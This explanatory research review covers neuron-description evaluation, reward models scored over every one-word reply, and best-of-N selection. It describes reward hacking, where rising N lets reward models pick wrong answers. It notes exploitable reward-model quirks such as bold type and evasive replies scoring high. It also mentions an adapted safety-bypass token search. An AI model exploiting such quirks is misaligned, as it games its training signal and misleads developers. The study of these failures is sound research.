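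The researchers also tried a model in which every image has its own error rate, averaging 23% but much higher for some images. This model allows a kappa of up to about 0.46, so it is compatible with the agreement they observed. With a prior of 5%, three yes votes now give a probability of about 36% instead of 66%, and two out of three give about 10% instead of 15%.

The simpler model estimated correlations slightly better. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that even nine ratings per image may be too few to learn each image's error rate. Their result is a good reason to use the simpler model for comparing descriptions, but not a reason to trust the 66% figure for a single image.

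Raters who take more care would help more than a better formula for combining ratings. When three of the researchers labelled images for the same ten neurons, their kappa was 0.774. If their errors were independent, each person was wrong at most about 6% of the time. At that rate, and with a 5% prior, two yes votes give a probability of about 93% that yes is correct. That figure is probably too high, because the three knew the study well and may have shared some blind spots, but two such raters would still be more convincing than three hurried ones. In the main study, kappa was only 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. This was partly due to the descriptions, since one method sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't look for in a picture.

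### Which descriptions did best

The main study compared five automatic ways of describing neurons on 100 neurons from each network. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted concept lists, limited to one concept per neuron for a fair comparison, had the highest average correlation at 0.21, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.15. The researchers think the concept lists did well because they were the only descriptions fitted to the whole range of activations. Two methods that use large language models to write more elaborate descriptions did no better than simpler ones, which the researchers attribute partly to a focus on the highest activations.

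The lead may be overstated, because the winning method itself uses a SigLIP model to choose concepts. If SigLIP wrongly detects violins in some images, the method may choose "violin" for a neuron that responds to them, and a prior based on SigLIP will then pull the raters' labels towards the same mistake. With the same prior for every image, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank, with scores of 0.126 against 0.102 for ResNet-50 and 0.102 against 0.093 for ViT-B-16. Neither gap was statistically significant. The method still came first on both networks and clearly beat the other three methods. Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 gave similar results, but SigLIP 2 may well share the original model's errors because it comes from the same family.

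In a separate test without raters, the researchers used the descriptions to choose neurons as detectors for classes from other image collections. For example, they would choose a neuron described as "cat" to find cats. They then measured how well each neuron worked. The same method came first on all three collections, though on one its AUC was 0.727 against 0.726 for CLIP-Dissect. So the correlation does seem to measure something useful to people who pick neurons by description.

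Even the best correlations were low. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could describe it well. Some neurons in ViT-B-16 had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats.

### Labellers who see a model's answer

In this study, SigLIP influenced which images people saw and how the researchers combined their answers, but raters never saw SigLIP's guesses. Many labelling tools show a model's suggestion and ask a person to check it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions with 410 people who marked themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing, in quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it. Some people saw no suggestions. Others saw labels from a language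 model as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

People adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the language model, its measured performance rose significantly, although its answers hadn't changed. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in most versions of the experiment, but they weren't faster. On the main set of conversations, they took 66 to 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without suggestions, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

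Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect. The researchers had mixed in quotes with answers that nearly everyone agreed on, and people who saw suggestions got these wrong no more often than people who didn't. The suggestions probably influenced people most on quotes where several answers were defensible. In a classifier audit, the equivalent would be items near the threshold, which may make up most of the flagged items.

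Schroeder and colleagues tested suggested labels, not bare scores such as 0.93, which might influence people less or more. It would be surprising if a score had no effect, and hiding it has no downside. *Beyond Top Activations* uses a model in safer ways. Reweighting corrects for the model's influence on which images people see, and a researcher who doubts the prior can replace it and recalculate. But once a suggestion has changed a person's answer, no calculation can recover what they would have said without it.

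Raters in *Beyond Top Activations* saw the description they were testing, which could have influenced their answers. Someone asked to tick images of "snow" may accept a white beach that they wouldn't have called snowy unprompted. Asking about each image separately should reduce this effect. Many earlier studies asked how well a description matched a whole group of images, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider less precise and less objective.

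### Recording more than one concept

Requiring labellers to choose one label per item can also distort the result, especially at the top of the ranking, where items tend to combine several concepts. Take the spam filter that adds points for pills and for shortened links. With one label per email, labellers would probably leave the links unrecorded in the 50 highest-scoring emails, even if they noticed them. If they could tick every property that applies, they would record both in nearly all 50. Single labels would do little damage in a random sample of the emails the filter flags, because hardly any of those contain both.

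There is little direct evidence for neurons or classifiers on whether raters should be allowed to give more than one answer. The closest evidence comes from *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), which studies how to check language models that grade other models' answers. It compares forced choices with ratings in which people record every answer they consider acceptable. Forced choices can lead to misleading evaluations when the instructions leave room for interpretation. If people consistently favour one acceptable answer over another, their forced choices alone can't show that they accept both. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that a format allowing for such ambiguity might have improved its own trial.

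The same paper gives indirect evidence that several concepts are worth recording. With labels from SigLIP, cutting the weighted lists from an average of 4.7 concepts to one lowered their correlation for ResNet-50 from 0.38 to 0.24. For ViT-B-16, where the lists averaged 1.8 concepts, it fell from 0.35 to 0.30. Extra concepts helped less in logical formulas, which don't give each concept its own weight. When INVERT, the best formula method, could combine three concepts, its correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.23 on ResNet-50 but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on ViT-B-16.

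Each extra concept also needs its own labels. At the study's price of $2.16 per concept per neuron, testing five concepts on one neuron would cost about $11 if raters judged each concept separately. Having them check for all five at once would probably be cheaper, but they may miss more with only a few seconds per image. The 23% error rate came from raters looking for only one concept.

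## Ten reward models scored on every one-word answer

A reward model can score hundreds of thousands of replies without human help, which is enough to cover every possible reply if the replies are short enough. Christian and colleagues did this in 2025 with ten open reward models and the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply, sorted the tokens by score, and read the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

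Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The tenth was the leaderboard's best 2-billion-parameter model. Developers make a reward model by retraining a language model, called the *base model*. Four of the ten started from Google's Gemma 2, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and six from Meta's Llama 3 family, whose vocabulary has about 128,000. Besides whole words, the vocabularies contain word fragments, other scripts, emoji and scraps of computer code.

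### What a complete ranking removes

BERT's neuron 221 seemed to change its meaning because its top ten examples differed between text collections. This can't happen when a reward model scores every one-token reply, because no higher-scoring token can be missing from the list.

The ranking still depends on the question and on the length of the reply. A Llama vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token replies, and scoring all of them for a single question would take half a year at a thousand replies per second.

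The highest-scoring answers also depend on which words are in the model's vocabulary. One Gemma-based model gave high scores to "felicity" and to "sonder", a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Both words drop out when the list is limited to tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share, so the Llama-based models never scored them as single tokens. The high score for "sonder" may not reflect Koenig's meaning, because the word also means "to probe" in French and "without" in Afrikaans.

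### Twenty-two tokens, nine words

Christian and colleagues print the top 22 tokens for two small models from one developer, a 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama. The Gemma list begins with "LOVE", "LOVE", "felicity", "love", "love", "Love" and "Love". The repeats differ only in a leading space, which the vocabulary treats as part of the token. Merging tokens that differ only in capitals, a leading space or a leading dot gives these counts:

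| Gemma-based model | Tokens | Llama-based model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 6 | freedom | 3 |
| felicity | 1 | love | 5 |
| sonder | 2 | life | 2 |
| wonder | 5 | connection | 1 |
| hope | 2 | imagination | 1 |
| bliss | 2 | opportunity | 2 |
| joy | 2 | unity | 2 |
| miraculous | 1 | loyalty | 1 |
| miracle | 1 | discovery | 2 |
| | | experience | 2 |
| | | peace | 1 |

The Gemma-based model's 22 tokens include only nine distinct words, and half of the tokens are forms of "love" or "wonder". A larger Gemma-based model is even more repetitive, with only six distinct words in its top 20 tokens. The first 12 are all forms of "love" or "joy", so they provide only two separate pieces of evidence.

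How often a word repeats in the list depends more on the vocabulary than on the reward model. "Love" can take six places because all six of its forms are single tokens, while "felicity" takes one, probably because its other forms are not. Among these 22 tokens, a leading space changes the score by about 0.03 at most, so a second "felicity" token would almost certainly have made the list. Common words tend to have more forms in a vocabulary, which makes a top list look more uniform and conventional than the model's preferences are.

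Near-duplicates can also occur in ordinary text. If a spammer sends one advertisement in twenty slightly different versions, the twenty highest-scoring emails may effectively be one example. An auditor should compare the scores of near-duplicates, because the differences may matter, and then merge them before counting anything. For example, the Llama-based model scores "LOVE" 0.97 points higher than "love", which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 72% chance that the capitalised version is preferred.

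### How far the models disagree

The two small models share only one word in the table. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' developer trained both on the same preference data, so the data can't explain why one ranks "love" first and the other "freedom".

The 2025 study measured disagreement across all ten models on a longer list of 7,530 things, people and concepts, described below. It used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by checking every pair of items:

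$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs of answers in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. All ten were leading models on the same benchmark, so a developer who swaps one for another may be changing more than they would expect from the benchmark.

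Christian and colleagues also tried to predict which models would rank the vocabulary similarly. A regression on base model and leaderboard position explained 80% of the variation in agreement between pairs of models, and leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of that. This result is hard to interpret because the three highest-ranked models were also the only ones with 27 billion parameters, and all three were based on Gemma. Ten models are too few to separate these factors.

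### The bottom of the list

Scores were skewed in all ten models, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring far above the rest. In the small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring token was about seven standard deviations above the average, while the lowest-scoring was only about three below it. The scores therefore distinguish more finely between high-scoring replies than between low-scoring ones, which suits training a chatbot to score highly.

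However, the bottom of the list contained tokens that couldn't have been guessed from the top. The 22 lowest tokens of the small Gemma-based model are mostly slurs, obscenities and words for violence. In the Llama-based model from the same developer, 18 of the lowest 22 are code fragments, such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma-based model's list reflects training to avoid harm and the Llama-based model's list reflects training to be helpful. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it because the developers of such models document their training data poorly.

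Both lists also include ordinary names for groups of people. Among the roughly 128,000 tokens scored by the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" has the second-lowest score, lower than "raping". In the Gemma-based model, "blacks" is among the 22 lowest-scoring tokens. Christian and colleagues think that such words appear disproportionately often in responses that raters reject, and that the reward model therefore learns to give the words themselves low scores. Hate-speech classifiers have similarly flagged harmless sentences that mention Muslims or mosques.

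A low score on this question is weak evidence of prejudice, though. "Pathologist" is also among the Gemma-based model's 22 lowest-scoring answers, and few people would take that as prejudice against pathologists. Most nouns are poor answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?", and the ranking doesn't show why a particular noun scored low.

### Asking for the worst thing instead

Asking the opposite question helps to separate the reasons. Christian and colleagues scored the vocabulary twice more, replacing "greatest" in the question with "best" in one run and "worst" in the other. The scores for "best" closely matched those for "greatest". Many tokens scored badly for both "best" and "worst", and a few scored well for both, so the "worst" ranking was not simply the "best" ranking reversed.

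They therefore ranked each model's tokens in two new ways, by the difference between a token's two scores and by their sum. A constant that one question adds to the scores of all its replies does not change either ranking, so these comparisons are fair even though comparing raw scores across questions is not. The difference shows what the model treats as good or bad, and the sum shows what it treats as an acceptable or unacceptable reply to either question.

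The original score combined two concepts, being a good thing and being a safe thing to say, and adding a second question separated them. For an 8-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork, 7 of the 20 highest-scoring tokens for "greatest" were evasions such as "disputed", "opinion", "Depends" and "Unsure", and the other 13 were words like "LIFE", "LOVE" and "imagination". Evasions dominate the top of the ranking by sum, while the top of the ranking by difference has none and is full of happiness, love, joy and puppies.

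The models seem to mark down the name of an ethnic, national, religious or sexual group whichever question it answers, rather than rate the group as a bad thing. No model has a group name among its 20 lowest tokens by difference, which are words like "war", "cancer" and "slavery". But in several models, group names fill much of the bottom of the ranking by sum. In the small Gemma-based model, they make up at least 14 of the 20 lowest tokens by sum, and "Jews" is the lowest. Those 20 also include "Germans" and "whites", so the penalty in this model isn't confined to minorities.

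The low score on the negative question is desirable, because no chatbot should answer "Jews" when someone asks for the worst thing ever. It is doubtful whether the answer should also score low on the positive question, and judging that requires some idea of how people would answer.

The wording also affected how finely the models distinguished replies. Christian and colleagues tested this with published lists that rate words as pleasant or unpleasant. For "greatest", scores rose more steeply with pleasantness among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones in 8 of the 10 models, and for "best" this was true of 9. For "worst", the models were on average more sensitive to differences among unpleasant words, but only 5 of the 10 showed this individually. They compare this to experiments in which people look at an option's merits when asked what to choose and at its faults when asked what to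 reject.

The paper also suggests that asking raters which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models poor at telling bad responses apart. A simpler explanation seems to be that "cancer" and "traffic" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a model has little reason to score them differently. Reversing the question tended to reverse the pattern, so it can't be a fixed weakness with unpleasant words.

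### Common words score higher

More common English words scored significantly higher in all ten models for the "best" prompt, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". A reward model should score a reply by its quality, regardless of how common the word is.

Pleasant words are more common in English, which could explain part of the preference for common words. After Christian and colleagues controlled for pleasantness, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The result for "worst" is the most convincing, because a preference for unpleasant words would favor less common ones. Language models learn word frequencies from their initial training text, and the researchers suspect that reward models inherit some of this from their base models.

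### Comparison with people's rankings

The study took its human standard from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things with Wikipedia pages and asks which they rank higher. The site had collected about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering 7,530 items. Christian and colleagues had the reward models score the same items as replies to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

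The average τ between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means that about 65% of pairs were in the same order in both. Agreement was weaker within the 100 items that people ranked highest (0.19) and weaker still within the lowest 100 (0.08). Both figures should be low because items in a narrow range are harder to order, but the gap between them fits the skew in the token scores. People ranked the Holocaust last, and most models ranked it considerably higher.

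Reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench did not necessarily agree more closely with people. The highest-ranked of the ten had the lowest correlation with the human ranking (0.29 on a different measure, Spearman's), and the small Llama-based model, ranked 19th, had the highest (0.54). The top-scoring answer also varied between models, and can evidently be a fluke. It was "Unconditional love" for five models, but "Sports bra" for one and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, for another.

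Some of the differences were very large:

| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The last row is the best evidence in the study that something is wrong with the scores for group names. People saw "Black people" as reasonable to rank highly, but the models ranked it near the bottom. The website's users were volunteers who may not be typical, and they saw pictures and answered a vaguer question. "Which do you rank higher?" can mean "Which is more important?", which would favor "the universe". These differences could explain a gap of a few hundred places, but are unlikely to explain one of more than 6,000. Testing whether naming a group also lowers the score of a full, sensible answer would require pairs of answers that differ only in the group.

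### Where "love" and "freedom" come from

The 2026 follow-up tested the same ten models with 54 wordings, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst. For each set of 27, the researchers combined three adjectives, three endings such as "ever" or "of all time", and three ways of requesting one word. They then compared the ranks of words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "freedom", and *communion* covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

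On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. So the contrast between the two small models didn't come from the wording of a single question, although all 54 questions are versions of the same question and its opposite.

The Llama-based models also favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models still averaged more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3), while Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

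To find the source, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Gemma base and a Llama base, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With about 100,000 or more pairs from another dataset, it mostly disappeared. But two existing models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model. Models trained from a third base, Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs didn't close that gap.

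The base models themselves show the same preferences before any reward training. Measuring this exposed a weakness of complete rankings. Let p and q be the probabilities that two language models give to a token as the reply. The obvious way to find where they differ most is to rank all tokens by log q − log p, but the extremes then go to junk that neither model would ever write. If p is one in a trillion and q one in a billion, the difference is 6.9. For a word with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, which changes what users actually see, it is only 2.3. The researchers therefore weighted the difference by the average probability:

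$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Under the weighted measure, the word scores 0.63 and the junk token almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and exactly those ten ranked highest. They also compared Llama with Gemma models of various sizes. In all 21 comparisons, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was one of the two tokens whose scores leaned most towards Gemma.

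A complete set of items includes a lot of junk, and some measures will rank the junk first. An auditor who scores such a set should check whether the system will ever receive the highest- and lowest-scoring items as input.

### From one word to whole answers

Chatbots rarely answer in one word, so Christian and colleagues also tested longer replies on the small Gemma-based model. They adapted a method that attackers use to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. It starts with any string of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score, keeping the length fixed.

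Many of the follow-up's results resembled the one-word results. Forms of "love", "life" and "joy" scored highest on the positive questions, and code scored lowest on every question. Replies that called the matter subjective scored high on both the positive and negative questions, and "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring two-token replies to both. The follow-up calls this preliminary evidence that the one-word findings generalise, which seems fair given that the results come from one small model.

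"LOVE" scored 4.59 by itself and 9.05 between pairs of asterisks, which chat programs display as bold type. The gain of about 4.5 points is six times the difference between the first and last of the top 22 tokens. For this model, putting the answer in bold affected the score far more than choosing between "love" and "miracle", and a ranking of single tokens could not have shown this.

Searches for longer replies also lose the main advantage of the one-word study, which is knowing that no higher-scoring reply exists. The result depends on where the search begins. One search began with a row of x's and ended with an ungrammatical string praising "authentic Love". Another began with a sentence about there being no objectively best thing and ended with an ungrammatical string about subjectivity that scored nearly the same.

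A chatbot is unlikely to write either string. Gibberish that was almost impossible before fine-tuning usually stays rare afterwards, unless the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak. The one-word rankings are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test in full answers, such as evasions, bold type and the names of groups. They don't show whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer, because "What is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer.

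## Best-of-N selection: whether a reward model's top answers are correct

Mathematics and programming problems have correct answers, so researchers can check whether a reward model's highest-scoring answers are right. This check matters most for best-of-N selection, which returns only the highest-scoring of N answers. When N is 64, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model that is reliable on the other 99% can still select many wrong answers.

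### From quality at each rank to the value of best-of-N

Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of possible answers to the same prompt that score lower. A random answer is equally likely to land at any rank. It beats the other N − 1 answers with probability $u^{N-1}$, and any of the N answers could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density $Nu^{N-1}$. Let Q(u) be the share of answers at rank u that are correct. The chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer is then

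$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used this identity to find the N at which further sampling starts to do harm. The identity depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that raw reward scores have no fixed scale. One pool of labelled answers is enough to calculate V for every N up to the pool's size.

For one hypothetical reward model, the share of correct answers rises steadily from 0% at the lowest rank to 80% at the highest. A second hypothetical model follows the same pattern, except that every answer in its top 1% is wrong.

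| N | First reward model | Second, with a bad top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 39% |
| 4 | 64% | 61% |
| 10 | 73% | 65% |
| 64 | 79% | 41% |
| 256 | 80% | 6% |

Benchmarks often test reward models on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The first reward model would score the correct answer higher in 77.8% of pairs and the second in 76.3%, so a developer would probably consider them equally good. At N = 64, however, the top-scoring answer is correct nearly twice as often for one model as for the other.

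An extra answer changes the result only if it beats the best answer so far, so going from N to N + 1 answers mostly tests the ranks around 1 − 1/N. A defect in the top 0.1% of ranks can't change the accuracy of best-of-64 by more than about 6 percentage points, but it can make nearly every best-of-5,000 selection wrong. So even if accuracy rises up to N = 256, it could still fall by N = 10,000.

### The contest between correct and incorrect answers

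Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. Yano and colleagues analyze this by comparing the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. At small N, the outcome depends on which kind of answer usually scores higher, and at large N, on which kind has the heavier upper tail.

| | Correct answers have the heavier tail | Incorrect answers have the heavier tail |
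|---|---|---|
| Correct answers usually score higher | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers usually score higher | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

A developer can use tests on pairs of answers to find out which row applies, but not which column. The top right cell is the dangerous one, because the reward model passes those tests and best-of-N improves at first. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow normal distributions, this cell applies when the incorrect answers' scores have a lower average but a wider spread, like those of the pill advertisements in the first constructed example.

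To estimate when incorrect answers take over, write μ for the average and σ for the standard deviation, with c for correct and w for wrong. The $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ rule for the highest of n normal scores applies to both groups, and setting the two maxima equal gives

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

and solving for n gives the crossover:

$$n^{*}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

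If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is e^5.56, or about 260. If the standard deviations differed by 0.4 instead, n* would be about 23, and if they differed by 0.2, it would be about 270,000.

The formula is also a first approximation, since it leaves out how common correct answers are and overstates how fast the maxima grow. Suppose half of all answers are correct and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3. By direct calculation, accuracy peaks at about 71% near N = 15. It is still about 64% at N = 260 and doesn't fall to 50% until N passes 3,000. Yano and colleagues warn that n* is not the exact optimum, although it was close in their simulations. In this example, a developer who used n* to choose N would generate far too many answers.

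They also examined real scores from six reward models, using 10,000 answers per problem, for 2,878 combinations of a problem and the model that answered it. In 71% of these combinations, correct answers scored higher on average, but incorrect answers' scores had a wider spread. For the four reward models with detailed results, accuracy averaged over all problems still kept rising from N = 32 to N = 8,192. For the smallest of the four, it rose from 32.6% to 37.3%.

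A large gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers can push the crossover to a very large N. When that smallest reward model scored Llama 3 8B's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, correct answers averaged 4.2 with a variance of 1.9, and incorrect ones averaged 1.1 with a variance of 5.3. The formula puts the crossover at an N of about 280. For an older model's answers to harder problems, correct answers averaged −0.93 with a variance of 9.6, and incorrect ones averaged −4.2 with a variance of 11, which puts the crossover at more answers than any developer could practically sample. These figures pool many problems, so they are only a rough guide to any one of them.

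Although accuracy rose on average, more sampling also made it much worse on some problems. On the problems where Yano and colleagues had identified a decline, the same reward model's accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Some fall was inevitable because these problems were chosen for showing a decline, but the reward model ended up selecting almost no correct answers.

One proposed method stops sampling early without labels. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for a problem, assumes that the higher one represents correct answers, and stops once it has passed the estimated crossover. At N = 8,192, this saved 21% to 32% of the sampling with almost no loss of overall accuracy. On the declining problems, accuracy at that N rose from 3.7% to 7.9% for the smallest reward model. The method can't serve as an audit, because it assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct, and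 in 11% of cases the incorrect answers had the higher average score.

### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

Whether a reward model's top answers are correct depends on the shape of its error distribution as well as the size of its errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple model in which the score is the answer's true quality plus a random error independent of quality. The table assumes that correct answers have a quality of 1 and incorrect ones 0. It shows the factor by which a given score multiplies the odds that an answer is correct, for three error distributions with increasingly heavy tails.

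| Error distribution | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 33 | 13,000 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With normal errors, an incorrect answer would need an error of 10 to score 10, while a correct one would need only 9, which is far more likely. Higher scores are therefore stronger evidence that an answer is correct, and best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, that evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise, so accuracy levels off. With Student's t errors, 9 and 10 are almost equally likely, so a score of 10 is little evidence of anything except a huge error. In that case, as N grows, best-of-N becomes no better than picking an answer at random.

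Better reward models delay this decline but don't prevent it. In simulations with very heavy-tailed errors, the best N was 12 when the correlation between scores and true quality was 0.5, and 32 when it was 0.95. With only slightly heavy tails, accuracy was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

Normally distributed errors are safe only if they are equally large for good and bad answers. If the worst answers have the largest errors, best-of-N can do worse than random selection. In one simulation of this kind, quality fell substantially as N rose beyond 32, even though the reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. Yano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the scores of incorrect answers have a wider spread.

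### An audit of the top ranks

These results suggest checking the top of the ranking directly. Gui and colleagues compare the highest-scoring answers to a prompt with all of the answers to the same prompt. With 32 answers per prompt, the statistic is

$$E_{\text{tail}}=(\text{share correct in the top 4})-(\text{share correct in all 32})$$

averaged over prompts. If half of the 32 answers are correct but only one of the top four is, that prompt contributes −25 percentage points. A negative average means that a random answer would be better than one from the top eighth of the ranking. Comparing answers within each prompt also prevents easy prompts from making the top look good.

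The width of the top group should suit the intended N. The top four of 32 contain the ranks that matter most when N is about 8, but a developer who plans to use N = 100 needs a larger pool and a narrower group. The top answers can be more accurate than average but less accurate than those just below them, so a positive result doesn't guarantee that accuracy is still rising with score. The audit also requires correct labels for every answer, which is easy when a program can check them and takes a lot of work otherwise.

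If someone measures accuracy at eight values of N and picks the one with the highest accuracy, luck will usually have raised that measurement, so accuracy will seem to fall at larger N even if the true curve is flat. Gui and colleagues therefore split the prompts into halves. They use one half to calculate the statistic and, if it is negative, to choose a limit on N. They then measure on the other half whether the limit improves accuracy, and repeat the process with the halves swapped. Because the second half isn't used to choose the limit, luck in the first half can't inflate the result.

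### A failure in mathematics and several in code

Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. In only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and scoring condition did the accuracy of the top-scoring answers clearly decline as N, the number of answers to choose from, grew. When Tulu 3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

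The failure seems to be at least partly due to the unusual format, in which the answer appeared as if the user had written it. When the researchers put a placeholder where the question had been and presented the answer as the chatbot's reply, the clear decline disappeared. Tulu's top 1% went from 3.1 points worse than the average answer to 5.0 points better. The question was still missing, so this result counts against the explanation that a reward model can't judge an answer without it. A developer who uses the reward model normally may never see this failure.

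A larger test used existing public data to compare 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Each prompt had 32 answers from one of four chatbots from 2024 or earlier. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming, the reward model's top four answers were worse than average. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 points by N = 32. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, choosing a random answer (N = 1) was better than best-of-N at any larger N, and accuracy was about 17 points lower at N = 32.

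The highest-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and include a description of it. An auditor who read them without running them might well have approved them, so reading seems to be a poor substitute for testing. These differences don't show what caused the high scores.

Failures also depended on which chatbot wrote the answers. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the ones Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points better than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were 12.7 points worse. A developer who switches chatbots should therefore repeat the audit, even if the reward model stays the same.

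Auditing the top-ranked answers was not clearly better than an ordinary test at predicting where a limit on N would help. The audit had an AUC of 0.983, while the share of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly had an AUC of 0.972, a difference that chance could easily explain. The six failing reward models ordered only 39% to 54% of programming pairs correctly, so their rankings were poor throughout. Defects confined to the top ranks, like the one in the invented example, are possible, but these data contain no clear case of one. With 32 answers per prompt, the study couldn't have detected a defect in the top 1%.

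Limiting N where the audit found a problem raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. *Soft best-of-N*, which picks an answer at random but favors high scores, relies less on the top-scoring answers. It did about as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.68 points. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit from soft selection in models that control robots, and no single degree of softness worked best for every measure and type of error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-N that stays closer to what the model would normally write, and proves that this version's performance doesn't decline as N grows.

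### How much the very best answers matter

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the best answers. They study fine-tuning, but the mathematics is similar for best-of-N. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exponential weighting described earlier is proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$ at rank u, whereas the best-of-N weight is proportional to $u^{N-1}$. When β is 0.1, the top 1% of ranks gets 9.5% of the total weight, almost the same as in best-of-10. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the original model, has much the same effect as raising N.

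Both papers therefore imply that a small error among the top-scoring answers can matter more than a large one elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues assume that answers of the same quality always get the same score, so the reward model can put levels of quality in the wrong order but can't make random errors. In Gui and colleagues' model, the problem instead comes from random errors, and whether more optimisation does harm depends on the tails of the error distribution. The reward models that failed on programming were bad at ranking in general, so those results also count against treating errors among the top answers as a separate problem in practice.

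Zhang and colleagues tested their claim that accuracy on the best answers matters more than accuracy on weaker ones. They used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model uses to score answers. GPT-4.1 improved each rubric by comparing two answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. When both answers were excellent instead of good, the rubrics' accuracy rose from 42.2% to 45.8% on strong answers and fell from 67.9% to 66.7% on weaker ones. Models trained with these rubrics won 36.8% of comparisons with a stronger model instead of 33.5%, which fits the claim.

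Another comparison fits the pattern less well. Using a more diverse set of excellent answers lowered accuracy on strong answers from 49.2% to 47.9%, but the trained model's win rate rose from 38.7% to 39.7%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Even the best rubrics ordered fewer than half of the pairs of strong answers correctly, partly because the researchers counted ties as errors.

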